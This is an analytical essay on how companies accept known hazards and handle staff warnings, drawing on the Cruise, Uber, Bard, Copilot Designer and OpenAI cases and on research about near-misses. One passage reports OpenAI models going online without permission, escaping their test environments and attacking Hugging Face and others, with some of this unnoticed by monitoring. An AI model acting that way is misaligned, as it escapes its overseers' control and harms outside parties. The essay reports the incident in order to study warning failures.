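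After a collision, the car could make an emergency stop and stay put, or pull over to the outermost lane to clear the traffic. The software chose between these based on where it had last tracked the object the car hit. Just before the impact, the woman was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from its lidar (laser sensors that measure distance). Only one raised leg was visible, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classed the collision as a less severe side impact, and ordered the car to pull over.

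The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off, which gave nobody time to overrule it. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

The car stopped after 20 feet because her body was holding back one of the wheels, and the software classified the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

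### Which warnings bear on the crash

The weakness with children did not cause the dragging, since the car had correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her for 36 seconds. The software classified her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but Exponent found that this had no effect on what the car did after the impact. Following a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person, so it still handled her as one, but its estimate of her position was wrong.

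The first collision better matches the signs that Cruise's cars took too little care near pedestrians in general. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The car in the Reddit video also accelerated towards people in a crosswalk. Koopman thinks this behaviour may have broken a California rule that drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk must reduce speed or take any other action needed for that person's safety. The car did shift slightly to the right within its lane, and Cruise could argue that this was such an action.

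A rough calculation suggests that more caution could have prevented the collision. The car accelerated while the woman stood in the crosswalk a few feet to the side. If it had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 42 feet from the point of impact when she landed in front of it, rather than 21.5. If the software had again taken half a second to start braking, the car would have covered another 10 feet and had more than 30 left to stop. Exponent calculated that it could stop within 21.5 feet even from 18.4 mph. The software might have reacted later to an obstacle further away, but the car would have had room for some delay.

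Exponent was less optimistic, stating in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. Yet by its own figures, the last moment for braking was 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan struck her. Exponent did list the car's failure to anticipate that she might end up in its lane as a contributing factor. Some Cruise employees thought it was unreasonable to expect a car to foresee this. But a cautious driver doesn't need to foresee it exactly, because slowing down near a person stranded in traffic helps with most of what could happen next.

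No published warning described the fault that led to the dragging, in which the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis could have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly after a collision. If so, the city's warnings about one hazard would have made another worse. But the software that Cruise later recalled dated back to October 2021, months before the city noticed the first emergency calls about blocked lanes in late May 2022. The complaints therefore cannot explain the original fault, though they may have discouraged Cruise from changing the manoeuvre.

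### What a record without collisions can show

Cruise supported its estimate for children partly by noting that no car had hit one. Its figure for the distance covered was "over five million miles of total driving", which may include miles with a safety driver on board. If we take all five million as driverless, which favours Cruise, the rule of three from the previous section gives an upper limit of three collisions per five million miles, or about one per 1.7 million. The record is therefore compatible with rates far worse than the one Cruise gave:

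| True rate of collisions with children | Chance of none in 5 million miles |
|---|---|
| One per 300 million miles (Cruise's estimate) | 98% |
| One per 30 million | 85% |
| One per 10 million | 61% |
| One per 3 million | 19% |
| One per 1.7 million | 5% |

Even if the cars were 30 times as dangerous to children as Cruise believed, they would more likely than not have had a clean record.

To support the estimate from mileage alone, Cruise would have needed to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child. The car in the October crash had covered about 5,000 miles since its first work order in June, or roughly 50 a day. At that pace, the 950 cars that Cruise later recalled would drive about 17 million miles a year and take about 52 years to reach 900 million.

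Cruise's miles also provided very little evidence of how its cars would behave around children during the day. Under its first permit for paid driverless rides, the company could carry passengers only between 10 pm and 6 am, when few children are on the street. Driving at night is a sensible way to protect children, but Cruise's staff acknowledged that the cars met small pedestrians so seldom that there was little data for estimating the risk.

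A company can still estimate the rate of a very rare event by breaking it into steps that it can measure. In an invented example, a car passes close to a child once every 1,000 miles, one in 1,000 of those children runs into its path, and the car fails to avoid one in 300 of those who do. Multiplying the three rates gives one collision per 300 million miles. Cruise could count the first from its logs and study the second in video of ordinary streets. For the third, about 900 staged dashes with a dummy and no contact would be enough, if the dummies moved like real children. An error in any step changes the result by the same factor, so if the true failure rate were one in 30, the estimate would become one collision per 30 million miles.

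The estimate for pits raises a different problem, which is growth. One occupied pit every four years is 0.25 a year, and the number rises with the fleet, assuming the new cars drive as much on similar streets:

| Size of fleet | Occupied pits entered per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| As when staff made the estimate | 0.25 | 22% |
| Twice as large | 0.5 | 39% |
| Four times | 1 | 63% |
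| Ten times | 2.5 | 92% |

Each car would be as safe as before, but a danger that managers could expect not to see for several years would become almost certain to occur within one year. SFMTA made a related argument that, because the cars mostly share the same software, one car's driving error could count as 200 errors if 200 cars would have done the same. In 2023 Cruise was seeking permission to add cars at its own discretion, which would therefore also allow it to increase the danger to road workers.

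### How to accept a known hazard

Any company with a complicated product will have to accept some hazards, at least while it fixes them. But it has to make sure that a hazard doesn't stay accepted indefinitely because nobody is required to renew the decision.

Each hazard needs one named owner with the authority to restrict or stop the service. A department cannot do this job because each member may assume that someone else is watching. The owner's bonus should not depend on the size of the fleet. The owner records who could be hurt and how, the estimated rate, and the basis for the estimate. Cruise's entry for children should have shown the 300-million-mile figure next to the admission that staff had few encounters to base it on.

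The owner then sets a limit, both per mile and per year for the whole fleet. If Cruise considered it tolerable for a car to drive into an occupied pit once every four years, it should not have expanded the fleet tenfold until the rate per mile was ten times lower. San Francisco proposed steps of 100, 200 and 400 cars, and Cruise could have checked the rate at each one. The limit should also cover less serious events that happen often enough to count. A car that drives past cones into a construction zone has come close to the feared accident even if there is no pit, and two such events in a month could be enough to pause driving near roadworks.

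Until the repair is ready, a company should reduce the danger with a temporary restriction that suits the hazard. Running fewer daytime hours helps protect children but does little for road workers, as the incident at 4:42 a.m. shows, and keeping cars away from excavations does nothing for children. Since Cruise's software could not reliably tell children from adults, the company could have had its cars treat every pedestrian as a possible child and slow down. It already used a similar rule after collisions, when its cars treated anything other than a vehicle as a person. Journeys would have been slower, and there would probably have been more complaints about blocked traffic.

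Someone also has to check that a restriction works. If Cruise cut its daytime service to protect children, its logs should show the cars passing fewer children, both per 1,000 miles and in total. If it routed cars around excavations, it could compare the zones on its map with the city's list of roadworks and count how often a car met cones that were not on the map. The mislabelled lane in the October crash is a reason to check such a map. If the restriction is a software change, staff should repeat the simulation or the test with a dummy that revealed the hazard.

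Finally, the acceptance should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after three months. The owner can renew it only by reviewing the latest figures and signing again. If nobody signs, the restriction tightens or the service stops. A larger fleet, a new city, a major software update or any injury should bring the review forward. Cruise's staff had known about the pits for more than a year, so a three-month limit would have required someone to approve that risk at least four times.

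### The recall and the end of the service

On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise had to decide whether to keep operating with a hazard that had just injured someone. Luu's notes on the law firm's report describe a meeting that day at which safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, said no. Vogt regarded the crash as an extremely rare event and weighed it against the company's overall safety record.

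The cars kept running for three more weeks. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere. By then it had searched its driving data and run simulations. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars drove 50 miles a day, they would have covered about a million miles in those three weeks, with a 1% to 10% chance of another such collision. Vogt and West did not have that estimate when they decided to keep the cars running, though they may have thought the odds acceptable.

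For the same fleet, 10 million to 100 million miles means one such collision every seven months to six years. The staff's estimate for occupied pits, one every four years, falls within that range. Cruise had kept driving for more than a year with the pit hazard, but it grounded its cars and issued a recall over the collision hazard. The comparison is imperfect, because the pit estimate was for an earlier fleet and a car might stop in a pit without hurting anyone. Cruise also had other reasons to pause, including the DMV's order and a wish to regain the public's trust. Even so, the estimated frequency of collisions helped to justify grounding the fleet in October, although a similar estimate for pits had not led Cruise to ground it before anyone was hurt.

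The recall covered the 950 cars running the driverless software. Cruise changed the part of the software that detects collisions, and said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It installed the new version in its supervised test cars and promised to update the driverless cars before they returned to the road.

NHTSA's investigation was wider than the recall. The agency had set out to learn whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians, and in its November *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), it asked how well the cars could identify children and people who had fallen. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency later analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, a broad category that included perceived near misses. Five were collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all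 five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian.

The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA closed the case on 14 January 2025 without ruling on how carefully the cars drove beforehand, because Cruise had gone out of business and none of its driverless software was still in use on public roads.

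## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the release

Cruise's staff failed to get the fleet grounded after the October crash, but they had at least raised the question with two executives who had the power to ground it. Staff at Uber, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also warned people above them, but some of those people could not act on the warnings or did not have to reply.

### Robbie Miller's email at Uber

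In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads, with a backup driver to take over if the software failed. On 13 March, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the tests, sent an 890-word email about safety to seven executives and lawyers. They included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, according to Highways Magazine's *Uber exec "warned of safety dangers before fatal crash"* (2018). The news site The Information made the email public that December.

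Miller complained about the cars, the drivers and the way the unit was run. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He said some backup drivers lacked proper training, and some kept their jobs "even if they repeatedly screwed up". Fortune (2018) quotes him as saying that the unit needed to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety". Uber had recently begun sending cars out with one backup driver instead of two, and Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller wanted the second one back.

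On 18 March, an Uber test car with one backup driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber then halted its tests (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). Miller left the company the same month.

In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, found that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its backup drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert, and it blamed all of this on the unit's safety culture. It also found that removing the second person had made the poor supervision worse. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as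 a pedestrian. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Miller's warning matches this failure far more closely than the warning about children matched Cruise's. He had criticised the drivers and the safety culture, and the NTSB criticised both. A second person in the car might not have saved Herzberg, since two bored people can both look away, but the driver would have found it harder to spend the drive looking at a phone with a colleague in the next seat.

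Uber's executives had only three full working days between the email and the crash. That was too little time for a proper investigation, but they could have taken a temporary measure, such as sending out half as many cars so that the same staff could work two to a car.

The way Miller sent the warning may also have made it easier to put off. He raised several problems in one message to seven people, and each could assume that another would deal with it. A separate note to Meyhofer, asking only for a second person in every car by Friday, would have been easier to answer and harder to leave until the following week.

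### Objections to Bard at Google

In February 2023, a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Bard was the chatbot Google was preparing to compete with ChatGPT. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal, is based on interviews with 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents.

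Google had also asked staff to try the chatbot shortly before its launch. One tester called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

In March, members of Google's responsible innovation group, which upheld the company's AI principles, submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said that Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

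Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

Both accounts could be accurate. The important question is whether the leaders saw the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready. Gennai's statement mentions risks and an analysis, but not that conclusion. If it never reached the leaders, they received a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written but did not know that the reviewers opposed the launch. If they saw it, they considered an expert objection and rejected it, as they were entitled to do.

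Google had some good arguments for going ahead. The launch was limited, and some employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg's article, published about a month after the launch, does not connect Bard with any injury. The testers were right that Bard made things up, but nobody has shown that anyone followed its advice on diving. Still, a disclaimer protects users better from a wrong date than from bad instructions for landing a plane, and Google could have blocked a few dangerous subjects without delaying the whole product.

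The reviewers' position was already weak before they wrote their evaluation. In December 2022, Gennai had told the group that products would still need a full score on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, with a few exceptions such as biometrics and products for children. Others said Google had restricted the mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice doubts. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

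The note contained a clear request, but none of its 7,000 viewers had a duty to answer it. A popular post can show managers that many colleagues share a concern, but it cannot replace a message to the person who will make the decision.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Microsoft released Copilot Designer, which makes pictures from written prompts, in March 2023, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Engineer Warns Company's AI Tool Creates Violent, Sexual Images, Ignores Copyrights*. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing it as a volunteer red-teamer that November, so his warning concerned whether to keep the product running.

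Jones found that the tool could produce harmful pictures even when the user had not asked for any. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, quotes an example that anyone could check. Given only the words "car accident", the tool sometimes added a sexually objectified woman to the scene. Other pictures showed violence or under-age drinking. CNBC later reproduced his results.

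Jones reported his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the image generator (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He asked the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer or, failing that, to change its age rating on smartphones, according to ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that Microsoft refused to take the tool down. Microsoft also advised Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the tool, and he did.

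In December, Jones posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn. By his account, a manager then told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it, and he reluctantly complied. He later contacted Washington state's attorney general and US Senate staff. On 6 March 2024, after three months of trying to get the problems fixed, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking the board for an independent investigation.

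Microsoft said that it appreciated Jones's work and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". He had already reported to the office responsible for the subject, so either that office was not one of those channels or the channels had not worked for him. Microsoft may have had a better reason to object to the LinkedIn post, since a public letter about weak safeguards can help people bypass them. That risk is also a reason to give the sender a private route that leads to an answer.

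Jones was advised to contact OpenAI, which could improve the model but could not withdraw Microsoft's product or change its age rating. He thought the core problem was in DALL-E, but he also pointed out that ChatGPT used the same model with different safeguards, which already dealt with many of the faults. Microsoft could have added similar safeguards without waiting for a new model.

After the letters became public, the tool appeared to filter its output heavily, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's summary of CNBC's reporting. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the change, though Microsoft may already have been working on the filters. Jones had supplied repeatable evidence and a choice of remedies, so a better-written warning would probably not have helped him much. He needed someone inside Microsoft who was required to decide on his request.

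### Warnings about model testing at OpenAI in 2026

Months before OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models, either to judge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no safeguards in response. Reporters who saw the messages describe the exchange in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

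The models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. This happened during testing, so a check just before public release would have come too late. OpenAI needed someone to decide whether the tests were safe enough to continue.

OpenAI's technical report adds two later warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. Around late May, an internal team noticed models going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff who investigated decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

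The June alert complicates the employees' case a little, because OpenAI did have some monitoring and it worked that day, but the staff who received the alert misjudged it. More alerts would not have helped if staff had treated them the same way. However, OpenAI disclosed in September that models had also gone online without permission on other occasions, which nobody noticed at the time. This supports the two employees' view that the monitoring had gaps. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times article, reports the disclosure.

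Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents during tests of their own models, so OpenAI might not have avoided the attacks even if it had added monitoring when its employees asked. But its executives reportedly responded by talking about the schedule, without saying whether or why they thought the existing monitoring was good enough.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some development. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It described the new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to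 the attack. The next month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, so by then staff warnings could change a release decision.

Other employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about the protection of its technology since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people described these warnings to reporters for AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it invested heavily in security and kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources. These warnings were about secrets,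 not a faulty product, but they show that a concern can reach a board years before the company responds on that scale.

### Writing a warning that someone can act on

A usable warning includes the fault, the evidence for it, the harm it is likely to cause, and the decision the sender wants. Most of the warnings above had some of these. The Bard note contained a clear request but little evidence, while the tester who asked about scuba diving had found a specific danger but made no request in the published extract. A warning that combined the two could have looked like the one below, which uses invented figures and dates.

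| Part | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Fault | Bard gives scuba divers unsafe instructions for returning to the surface |
| Evidence | A diving instructor judged 9 of 40 answers dangerous. The conversations and the model version are attached |
| Likely harm | A diver who follows one of these answers could be seriously injured or die |
| Decision requested | Block questions about diving before the launch, or postpone it. Please answer by Friday 10 March |

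A tester can ask 40 questions and mark the answers in perhaps an afternoon. Nine dangerous answers out of 40 is 22.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 38%. Even 12% is alarming if the questions are typical of what divers ask. The tester should say how they chose the questions, because 40 attempts to trick the chatbot would show something different from 40 ordinary questions.

Each warning should deal with one fault, so that the receiver cannot answer the easy part and overlook the rest. It should also separate what the sender saw from what they think caused it. Jones could show that the prompt "car accident" produced sexualised pictures, but Microsoft could have disputed his view that the core problem lay in OpenAI's model without disputing the pictures.

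The request should be proportionate to the evidence. Someone who has seen one odd conversation might ask for two more days of testing, while someone who can reproduce a dangerous fault can reasonably ask for a delay. It helps to offer a smaller alternative, as Jones did with the age rating, because a manager who refuses both then has to explain why even the smaller change is too much.

Some testers notice a problem before they can name it, as when a member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team said that a version of GPT-4o felt off. These testers can attach the five conversations that bothered them most and ask for someone to investigate before the release. A colleague who knows the procedure should help them complete the warning, because a rule that rejected every incomplete warning would mostly silence people who had noticed something new.

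### Choosing who receives it

The warning needs one named receiver who can stop the release, or the test, without asking anyone else. The sender can copy in other people, but the sender should know who has to answer. If a company cannot name this person, a warning form will not solve that problem. The receiver also needs a deputy, because a launch may happen while the receiver is on holiday.

Warnings sent up through a hierarchy often get lost. If serious warnings have to pass through four managers, and each manager forwards 80% of them, only 41% reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Letting staff write directly to the decision-maker removes that loss, though the decision-maker will also receive more weak warnings.

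An assistant can sort warnings, remove duplicates and ask for missing details, but should not be able to close or rewrite a warning. Anyone who passes a warning along can add comments below the original text. At Google, this would have let Gennai add her own list of risks while keeping the reviewers' conclusion visible to the senior leaders.

The receiver should not be judged only on releasing products on time. According to Gennai, the leaders who approved Bard came from product, research and business. People in those roles understand the consequences of a delay, which should inform the decision, but someone with equal authority should also be responsible for what happens to users after the launch. A receiver judged only on preventing harm could get the best record by blocking every release. The company can judge the receiver on delivery, serious faults after release and whether they answered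 warnings by the deadline.

People also do not always welcome warnings that criticise their own work, even when their job gives them good reason to want such reports. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied dismissively in a shared Slack channel, according to 凤凰网. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. When a warning concerns the recipient's department, someone from outside that department should also read it and sign the reply.

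In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw through OpenAI's official reward programme for people who find bugs. The report stalled until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and some friends at OpenAI directly, and they responded promptly. A company could test its own channel by sending a realistic practice warning through it every few months and timing how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act. The channel needs repair if staff without personal contacts wait three weeks for an answer that others get in an hour.

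### Answering by a date

The receiver should answer in writing before the company takes the step that worries the sender. For a planned launch, an answer two working days beforehand gives the sender time to correct a misunderstanding. A warning about a product already in use needs a quicker first answer. Uber's executives could not have investigated all of Miller's complaints in a day, but they could have decided within a day whether to put two people in each car while they investigated.

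If the recipient doesn't answer by the set date, the warning should go automatically to their superior, or to the board if they have none. The sender should not have to chase an executive, since many employees will stop after one reminder.

A useful answer to a warning gives the decision, the name of the person who made it, and a reason that addresses the reported fault. If OpenAI's executives thought the monitoring was adequate, they could have described what it recorded and who watched it. If they thought it was inadequate but wanted to continue, they could have written that they accepted the danger until a certain date, and what staff would do in the meantime. Either answer would have given the two employees something to check, unlike a reply that the tests must finish on time, which could be given to almost any warning.

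The answer should also state what would change the decision. An executive might agree to continue a test on condition that staff stop it if a model goes online without permission. If an alert comes weeks later, on-call staff will know what to do, even if they never saw the original warning.

The sender should have one chance to appeal to someone outside the product's chain of command, such as a board member responsible for safety. After that, a company can fairly expect employees to accept an ordinary commercial decision they dislike, but not to stay silent about a serious danger to the public. Employees need to know which regulators they may contact and what they may disclose.

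Senders will also watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. In October 2026, three workers whom OpenAI had fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputed this and said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A company may have to discipline someone who has also raised a warning, and colleagues will wonder whether the two are connected. A dated record of the warning and its answer, which the sender may keep or later obtain, would help an outsider judge such a dispute. Someone who did not work with the sender or the receiver should also review any dismissal that follows a warning.

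## Why managers set warnings aside

A warning can reach the right executive in time, with sound evidence, and still change nothing. Some executives who ignore warnings are greedy or careless, but research on earlier disasters has found causes that affect conscientious people too. A colleague can notice signs of most of these causes before the decision is made.

### How NASA got used to a faulty seal

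On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F. They feared that cold would weaken the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the booster's segments. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

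The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought the Challenger disaster was a typical case of misconduct. The federal commission's report seemed to describe managers who knew about the flaw and took the risk anyway. But when Vaughan read the original documents in the National Archives, she concluded that the commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used, and so had misread how they made the decision to launch. NASA had a clear procedure for approving launches and followed it consistently.

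In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people in an organisation depart from its standards in small steps until the departures look normal to them. Engineers could not observe the shuttle's O-rings during a flight, so they worked out what had gone wrong after the shuttle returned and fixed it. The shuttle kept coming back, the fixes appeared to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. By January 1986, anyone who objected had to argue against a long run of safe returns. The engineers did not have enough cold-weather data to win that argument, even though none of the earlier launches had been as cold as Challenger's.

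Vaughan did not deny that the schedule mattered, but she added two other causes: groups within NASA kept knowledge to themselves, and people played down or explained away unwelcome test results. If she is right, enforcing the launch procedure more strictly would have done little good, because the managers were already following it.

While a decision is still open, it helps to listen for the reason people give for tolerating a fault. "We have seen this before and nothing happened" becomes more persuasive every week, even if nobody learns more about the fault. "We know what causes it, and here is why it can't get worse" is a much better reason, provided someone can show the evidence. Cruise's staff had known for more than a year that its cars had trouble with construction pits. That is long enough for a hazard to become familiar, but the published documents do not establish that the cars kept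 running because of that familiarity. Vaughan's label is also easy to apply with hindsight.

### Treating a near-miss as a success

Safe outcomes are persuasive partly because people are bad at telling a success from a lucky escape. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In the paper's first study, participants read about a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near-miss or failure, and rated the manager. Both the students and the NASA staff and contractors rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one. Their ratings of the manager whose project failed differed from both.

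In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near-misses made riskier choices than people who did not. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) gives figures for one experiment, in which participants controlled a simulated Mars rover. They were told of a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Driving on therefore carried a 38% risk of wrecking them (0.95 × 0.40). Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

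A run of good results should change a sensible person's mind a little, so it was reasonable for the rover's drivers to take notice of it, but it is hard to judge how much it should count. Suppose a manager thinks a fault causes a serious incident in either 10% of releases or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. The average risk is 5.5%. After five releases without an incident, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, lowers the chance that the higher figure is right from 50% to 38%, and the average risk to 4.4%. That drop of about one percentage point is much less reassurance than most people would take from five releases without an incident.

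Dillon and Tinsley found that participants could give the same odds of failure as before, yet feel that the danger was smaller and act on that feeling. This error is hard to catch in a meeting because a manager may quote the correct risk figure and then decide as if it were lower. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of the case at hand.

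The way a near miss is described affects whether people take precautions afterward. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) describes an experiment with a hurricane threat. People who heard that an earlier storm had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing about earlier storms, unless the account included vivid bad news. General appetite for risk was the same in every group, but people who heard about a harmless storm became more optimistic, and this optimism explained why they were less likely to protect themselves.

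When companies write up an incident, they can make a repair far more likely by describing how close it came to causing harm. "The car entered a construction zone; no injuries" encourages readers to treat the incident as a success. "The car passed two metres from a worker, who had stepped back a moment earlier" describes the same incident but shows that the worker could have been hit.

These experiments asked people to imagine decisions, and nobody's job depended on the simulated rover. But people also take more risk after good luck when they can win money. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. In most versions, payments ranged from 25 cents for a bet that could not lose to $8 for five correct guesses. In three experiments, those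 who had happened to guess well placed riskier bets, although earlier tosses plainly have no effect on later ones. An earlier experiment, which offered only a yes-or-no choice, found no such effect.

*What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes a study of two decades of problems on unmanned NASA missions. The study found that NASA recognised more near-misses when its leaders stressed the importance of the project and put safety ahead of other goals. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during the launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and each time it had landed safely.

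Luck also affects careers. *Bold or reckless* asked people to compare an employee who had taken a risk with one who had avoided it, on a scale where 50% meant equal prospects. When the risk had paid off, they put the risk-taker's chances of being the one promoted at 79%, and of being the one laid off at 27%. If real employers behave like this, a company will gradually fill its senior posts with people who overrode warnings, were lucky, and believe that testers worry too much.

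### Why staff stop warning

Safety warnings about BP's Texas City refinery did not reach the company's chief executive before an explosion there killed 15 people and injured nearly 200 in March 2005. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, writing in Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), reports that the same tower had released a cloud of flammable vapour six times in the previous ten years. Staff investigated each release but never questioned the tower's design. The refinery's specialist in this kind of accident asked for a "seat at the management table" but did not get one. People around the chief executive thought he did not welcome bad news about safety, so nobody told him how cost-cutting was affecting the refinery.

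Employees elsewhere make similar calculations. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people, 34 of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. About a quarter said they expected speaking up to make no difference.

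Employees who stay silent out of fear need a different remedy from those who think reporting is futile. A promise not to punish anyone may reassure a frightened employee, but it does nothing for one who has sent three reports and had no reply. Writing a fourth would take time and perhaps use up goodwill, and that employee's experience suggests it would achieve almost nothing.

When testers stop reporting faults, managers may mistake the silence for good news. Suppose ten testers notice the same fault, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If unanswered warnings have cut each tester's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance of getting any report falls to 40%, though the fault is just as obvious. A sudden drop in complaints after a contested release is worth investigating. Someone outside the team could ask a few testers in private what they have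 stopped reporting.

It is hard to say how much silence contributed to the AI failures. Forty interviews cannot establish how common it is, and employees at Google and OpenAI did speak up. OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots as early as 2020, when people were falling in love with companions on Replika, an app that used the company's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Krueger later said that the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But the public record favours people who spoke up, because reporters cannot find warnings that people decided not to write.

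### Competition and growth targets

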